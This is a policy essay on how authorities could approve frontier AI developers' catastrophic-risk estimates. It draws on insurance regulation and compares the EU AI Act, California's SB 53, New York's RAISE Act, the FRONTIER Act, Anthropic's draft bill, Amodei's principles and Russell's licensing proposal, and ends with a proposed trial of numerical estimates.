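A liability insurer has a different reason to estimate the risk accurately. It loses money if it charges too little. It can charge riskier customers more, inspect them, or refuse cover until they improve. But insurance creates moral hazard, meaning customers have less reason to be careful when someone else will pay for an accident.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) analyses when the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect. Insurers have the most potential to reduce risk where the customer would otherwise take too little care, for example because it could not pay for all the damage it might cause. Whether they achieve that potential depends on the type of risk, the customer, the insurer and the market. Some past insurers have funded safety research and enforced safety codes. Others have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking.

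Trout considers insurance most promising for catastrophic accidents that harm people who aren't the insured company's customers, since ordinary market pressure does little to prevent those. For frontier AI, Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a single specialist insurer that the developers own jointly. The requirement would exclude pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover, so that a developer couldn't meet it by pricing its own risk. A jointly owned insurer would give each developer a reason to object to the others' carelessness, though all of them would still prefer low premiums and light inspections.

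Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an early specialist in AI insurance, and so has a professional interest in the idea. The current market is also far from able to carry it out. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies. Specialist cover is usually capped at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI's total cover is reportedly about $300 million.

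Insurers are reluctant to cover AI for the same reasons that AI risk is hard to model. CSIS explains that insurers lack data on how often losses occur, can't see how customers use and control AI, and can't reliably say how large a loss could be. One faulty AI model could also lead to thousands of claims at once.

A low limit on cover weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent the worst accidents, where a risk threshold matters most. An insurer that covers only the first $300 million of damage loses the same amount in a $300 million accident as in a $100 billion one, so it has good reason to prevent moderate accidents but no additional reason to prevent a catastrophe.

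Raising the limit would not be enough if the insurer had too little capital to pay. Under the one-in-200 rule, an insurer whose only risk was a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $10 billion loss would need no capital, because its 99.5% value at risk would be zero. Lawmakers would have to set a stricter capital rule for such an insurer. A government guarantee, which CSIS proposes preparing for catastrophic AI losses, would help victims but reduce the insurer's incentive to prevent the loss.

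Even limited insurance could give the supervisor an independent estimate of the risk to compare with the developer's. Suppose an insurer charges $20 million a year to cover a single $1 billion loss. Part of the premium pays for costs, profit and uncertainty, so the insurer probably thinks the annual chance of the loss is below 2%. If the developer has told the supervisor the chance is 1 in 10,000, the premium is up to 200 times the expected claims based on the developer's figure, and the supervisor should ask both companies for their evidence.

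## Which authorities could approve AI risk models, and under what law

Floors, outside estimates and penalties all need an authority with the legal power to impose them. In December 2026, no authority in the European Union, the United States or Britain could approve or refuse an AI developer's risk estimate as the PRA can an insurer's model. The European Commission comes closest. (The comparisons with insurance below are inferences, and the figures in worked examples are illustrative.)

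### What an approving authority needs

Model approval in insurance rests on seven legal foundations:

1. A legal standard, such as the 99.5% level and the tests for models.
2. A duty to submit evidence that the model meets the standard.
3. Access to staff and records. The supervisor can read the documents behind the model and question the people who built it.
4. Power to refuse or attach conditions.
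5. A fallback rule, such as the standard formula.
6. Funding. Insurers pay for the PRA through fees.
7. Appeal. EU insurance law lets an insurer challenge the supervisor's decisions in court.

### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from such models. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

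A developer can demonstrate compliance by following the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, under which it writes its own risk acceptance criteria. The developer defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. The developer explains how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin, and may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. It is also asked to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words rather than numbers.

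The Code therefore allows numerical risk limits but does not require them. One developer could set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year while another ruled out "significant help to novices", and both might comply. Developers send the Commission a report on each model but do not have to wait for approval before releasing it. If the Commission rejected a developer's criteria, it would have no standard set of capability thresholds to apply instead.

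### American state laws

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under California's SB 53, developers face financial penalties if they break the commitments in their own published frameworks, as Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill. Because those commitments become the legal standard, cautious developers have a reason to promise less.

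California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A risk threshold also needs a probability and a period, which this definition omits. A legislature could easily add "with a probability above 1 in 10,000 a year", but it would still have to find someone to judge the estimates, since SB 53 gives no official the power to refuse a release.

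New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. The office can't approve risk models, but its staff will work alongside people whose job is to examine insurers' calculations.

Massachusetts may go further. Its Senate voted in July to require that independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The House version of the bill omits this requirement, and the proposal lapses unless both chambers agree by 5 January.

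California's choices may matter most for now. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the way the state implements SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

### The US federal government

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, Roll Call reported. By October, the government had not published the framework for these reviews. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers. Without a published framework, developers can't prepare evidence for the reviews, and the public can't tell whether the reviewers consider any estimate of risk.

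The government has also shown it can stop a model without new legislation. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

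That outcome looks like conditional approval, but without a published standard, another developer can't know which safeguards would have satisfied the government. Nationality is also a poor guide to who might cause a catastrophe. Egan, a former government lawyer, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that until Congress acts, the government can suspend American developers' main products with little warning.

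This is a good argument for a written approval procedure, and developers have reason to accept it. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) likewise treats the episode as evidence that everyone involved needs a more stable system.

### Britain

Britain has no law specific to frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests AI models by agreement with their developers and can't compel them to cooperate. The PRA knows how to approve insurers' risk models but has no authority over AI companies. A short law could give the institute the power to approve AI developers' risk models, and the PRA could lend it staff.

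### Existing regimes compared

| Power | EU | California and New York | US pre-release reviews | US export controls | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Developer's own criteria, within the Code | Mainly the developer's own framework | Unpublished | National security, with no published risk test | None |
| Duty to submit evidence | Yes, a report on each model | Public reports and incident reports | Voluntary | None specific to risk estimates | Voluntary |
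| Staff and records | Documents and the model | No general access for risk reviews | Unpublished | No routine access for risk reviews | By agreement |
| Refusal or conditions | Can restrict or withdraw a model | None | None in law | Can stop access at once | None |
| Fallback rule | None | None | None known | None | None |
| Funding | EU budget | None for approving risk models | Agency budgets | Agency budgets | Government budget |
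| Appeal | EU courts | Courts, over penalties | Unpublished | Mostly exempt from the usual court review | Not needed |
| Numerical threshold | None | For harm, not probability | None known | None | None |
| Burden of proof | Developer justifies its criteria, but the Commission needs serious grounds to order changes | State proves a violation | Unknown | In practice, the developer | None |

### The FRONTIER Act

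The main bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. LegiScan lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill's strictest duties apply to developers that, over three years, have more than $5 billion of revenue and spend at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

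That standard would permit more risk as a model became more profitable or useful. Suppose a developer expects its model to produce $200 billion of benefits a year, and the only catastrophe it could cause would do $10 trillion of damage. If "outweigh" refers to expected values, the model passes as long as the annual probability of the catastrophe is below 2%. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would be 200 times stricter. The developer would presumably also supply much of the evidence about benefits, so it could pass by exaggerating the benefits or understating the risk.

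The bill's licensing rules come closer to model approval than its standard does. To get a licence, a verifier must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The government grants the licence only if it finds the whole plan adequate, and must revoke the licence if new technology makes the methods obsolete. Federal officials would approve in advance a method of judging risk, although the method would belong to the verifier instead of the developer. If the government required quantitative methods, verifiers would have to produce something like an approved risk model.

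The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, after which the Secretary can renew it on a new finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that this would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model on those grounds, which should prevent a repeat of June's improvised directive.

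However, "imminent" is the wrong test for a numerical limit. A model with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of causing a catastrophe would exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000 tenfold, but nobody could call the catastrophe imminent. To enforce such a limit, the authority would need the power to refuse permission even when there is no emergency.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's essay

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

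Anthropic's draft AI bill would make approval of risk models almost impossible. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block an AI model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving it available.

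Hashim also says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, told critics the text did not include everything the company wanted in law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised revisions.

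Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much stronger powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His proposal has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the industry's overall pace. Government agencies or organisations they license would test every frontier model. The government could use a defined administrative process to block releases and internal training that posed an "unacceptable risk". The evaluators inside companies would have "roughly employee-like access", according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

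The essay's proposals would give an approving authority most of the access it needs, but "unacceptable" needs a definition. Without a definition, a developer could complete every assessment and still not know what result would stop a release.

### Russell's case for licensing

Stuart Russell's proposal assigns the burden of proof most clearly, because developers would have to prove before release that they met the government's limits. Nuclear regulation is similar, since operators need a licence and must make the safety case themselves.

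Of the four proposals, only Russell's includes a numerical probability. A licensing law could keep Russell's burden of proof but replace the extinction limit with a higher probability limit for a less extreme harm. The law would also need a fallback rule for developers whose proof failed.

| Power | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's essay | Russell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Imminent risk of a stated harm | "Unacceptable risk" | Risk below a government limit |
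| Duty to submit evidence | To a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months | To evaluators, who assess periodically | At each new training run or internal deployment | Before release |
| Staff and records | Yes, for the verifier | Evaluators examine models and practices | Yes, for evaluators inside the company | Not detailed |
| Refusal or conditions | Emergency orders only | Court order only | Government can block release or training | No proof, no release |
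| Fallback rule | None | None | Not among the five principles | None |
| Funding | Registration fees, and developers hire verifiers | Developers may pay evaluators | Not among the five principles | Not detailed |
| Appeal | Hearing, then federal court | Court decides from the start | Defined administrative process | Not detailed |
| Numerical threshold | For harm, not probability | For harm, not probability | None for risk | Yes, for extinction |
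| Burden of proof | Government, for an order | Government | Apparently the government, for a block | Developer |

### Why the burden of proof matters so much

When evidence is poor, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Suppose the risk limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and the evidence is consistent with any risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. A developer required to prove that its model's risk was below the limit would fail. If the government instead had to prove that the risk was above the limit, it would fail too, and the model would stay on the market. Most estimates of catastrophic AI risk are at least this uncertain, so a law that copied the insurers' calculations but put the burden on the government would rarely block a model.

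American constitutional law may limit how far Congress can shift that burden. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system for them include free-speech protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor, not the distributor, to carry the burden of proof and get a prompt court decision. If courts applied that rule to weights, developers could still bear the burden for services they run themselves, but might not for publishing the weights, which is irreversible.

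### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. People who make this charge usually mean that large companies welcome expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* made the milder point that Anthropic was trying to set the terms of the debate with its June proposals.

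The charge has some support in insurance, where the cost of an internal model puts small insurers at a disadvantage. Approval could similarly let large AI developers release models more widely while small ones stayed under the fallback rule. But a small developer whose models are below the capability thresholds would lose nothing. The FRONTIER Act also limits its heaviest duties to the largest spenders, which spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

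Companies can also capture a regulator by weakening its rules, and this seems the greater danger for model approval. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI warned that evaluators under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The FRONTIER Act's licences would reduce that problem but not remove it, because the developer still chooses its verifier. The authority could easily remedy this by assigning verifiers and collecting the fees itself.

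Before the leak and the November essay, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. Their letter (ARI, 2026) also called for mandatory independent audits.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's draft reflects more fear of rules enforced against the company alone than concern for rules that bind everyone. After the June directive, that fear had some basis. Published tests, written reasons and a right of appeal would protect developers from a hostile government, and would also protect the public from one too friendly to developers.

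### Competition with other countries

The competition objection is that Chinese developers can catch up while American developers wait for approvals. Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with strict export controls on chips, limits on China's remote access to data centres and better protection of model weights. This could preserve the American lead if the controls slowed Chinese developers at least as much as approvals slowed American ones, but nobody can guarantee that they would.

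The objection is strongest when approval is required for training or internal use, because the delay would slow research, where rivals could gain most. Requiring approval for public releases would delay revenue but let a developer continue its research. A first law could therefore cover only releases, though it would miss dangers that arise inside the company, such as theft of the weights or loss of control during testing.

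A restriction also achieves little if users can switch to an equally dangerous product. Comparable capabilities were available elsewhere during the Fable shutdown, which made the controls hard to sustain. A national approval law should apply to every developer that sells in the country, as the EU's does. It still could not stop people from downloading weights published abroad, a problem that only an international agreement could properly address.

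### False precision in law

Suppose the law limits a risk to 1 in 10,000, the developer estimates it at 1 in 12,000 and the authority estimates it at 1 in 8,000. A court might have to choose between two estimates too close for anyone to tell which is more accurate. Under Anthropic's draft, the court itself would have to settle the scientific dispute, whereas under the FRONTIER Act's rules for emergency orders, it could overturn the government's decision only for faults such as arbitrary reasoning.

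An approved number could also mislead a jury after a disaster. The developer could cite the government's acceptance of its risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 as evidence that it had taken care. A law on model approval should state that approval is no defence in a claim for damages.

If the law doesn't specify a number, verifiers can disagree about how much risk is acceptable without the public knowing. One might accept a 1-in-100 annual risk while another accepts no more than 1 in 100,000, which is a thousandfold difference in protection. The best argument for putting numbers in law is that they expose this disagreement. The law can do this by requiring developers to report a number, even before it requires them to meet one.

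### A trial without a binding number

The smallest useful change is a duty to submit an estimate, combined with a power to question it. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it could add a section like this one (illustrative wording), addressed to the official who would run the new system:

> Twice a year, a very large frontier developer shall give the Under Secretary a numerical estimate of the annual probability of each scenario the Under Secretary specifies, and the records supporting each estimate. The Under Secretary may question the staff responsible and shall give the developer a written opinion. The opinion shall not restrict any model, and no party may use it in court as evidence that a model is safe. This section expires after three years.

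The trial would need a duty to submit evidence, access to staff and records, and a modest budget. It would not need a fallback rule or a full appeal procedure, because no release would depend on the opinion. Penalties would apply only to developers that submitted nothing or misreported the facts.

The EU could probably run a similar trial without amending the AI Act. Developers that follow the Code already estimate probability and severity, so a revised Code could require numerical estimates for a few common scenarios. Britain could begin with a voluntary trial, but the developers most likely to get a bad opinion would opt out.

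Each round could take six months:

1. The authority publishes its criteria, adapted from the insurers' tests, and eight scenarios, including one without AI.
2. Developers submit their estimates and records within two months.
3. Two teams of reviewers, working separately, question each developer and write an opinion: approve, approve with conditions or refuse.
4. Outside testers measure some of the inputs, such as how many attempts it takes to get past a safeguard.
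5. The authority publishes the opinions and the test results, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

The authority should decide in advance what would count as failure. If the two teams disagreed on more than a quarter of the submissions, the criteria would be too vague to put into law. If fewer than 70% of the measured inputs fell within developers' 90% confidence ranges, the estimates would be too unreliable to control releases. If developers' estimates for the scenario without AI still differed a hundredfold after two rounds, the developers would not be ready for a common limit.

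Such a trial would reveal much more about the method than about developers' incentives to underestimate risk. German banks' estimates showed no general downward bias until they affected capital requirements, and AI developers might be equally honest while nothing was at stake. To test for bias, the authority could randomly choose half the scenarios and attach a small consequence to their estimates, such as fewer inspections the following year for developers with low estimates. With five developers and eight scenarios, 20 of the 40 estimates in each round would carry the consequence. If those 20 were consistently several times lower than the rest, lawmakers would have evidence of bias before they let an estimate decide whether a model could be released.
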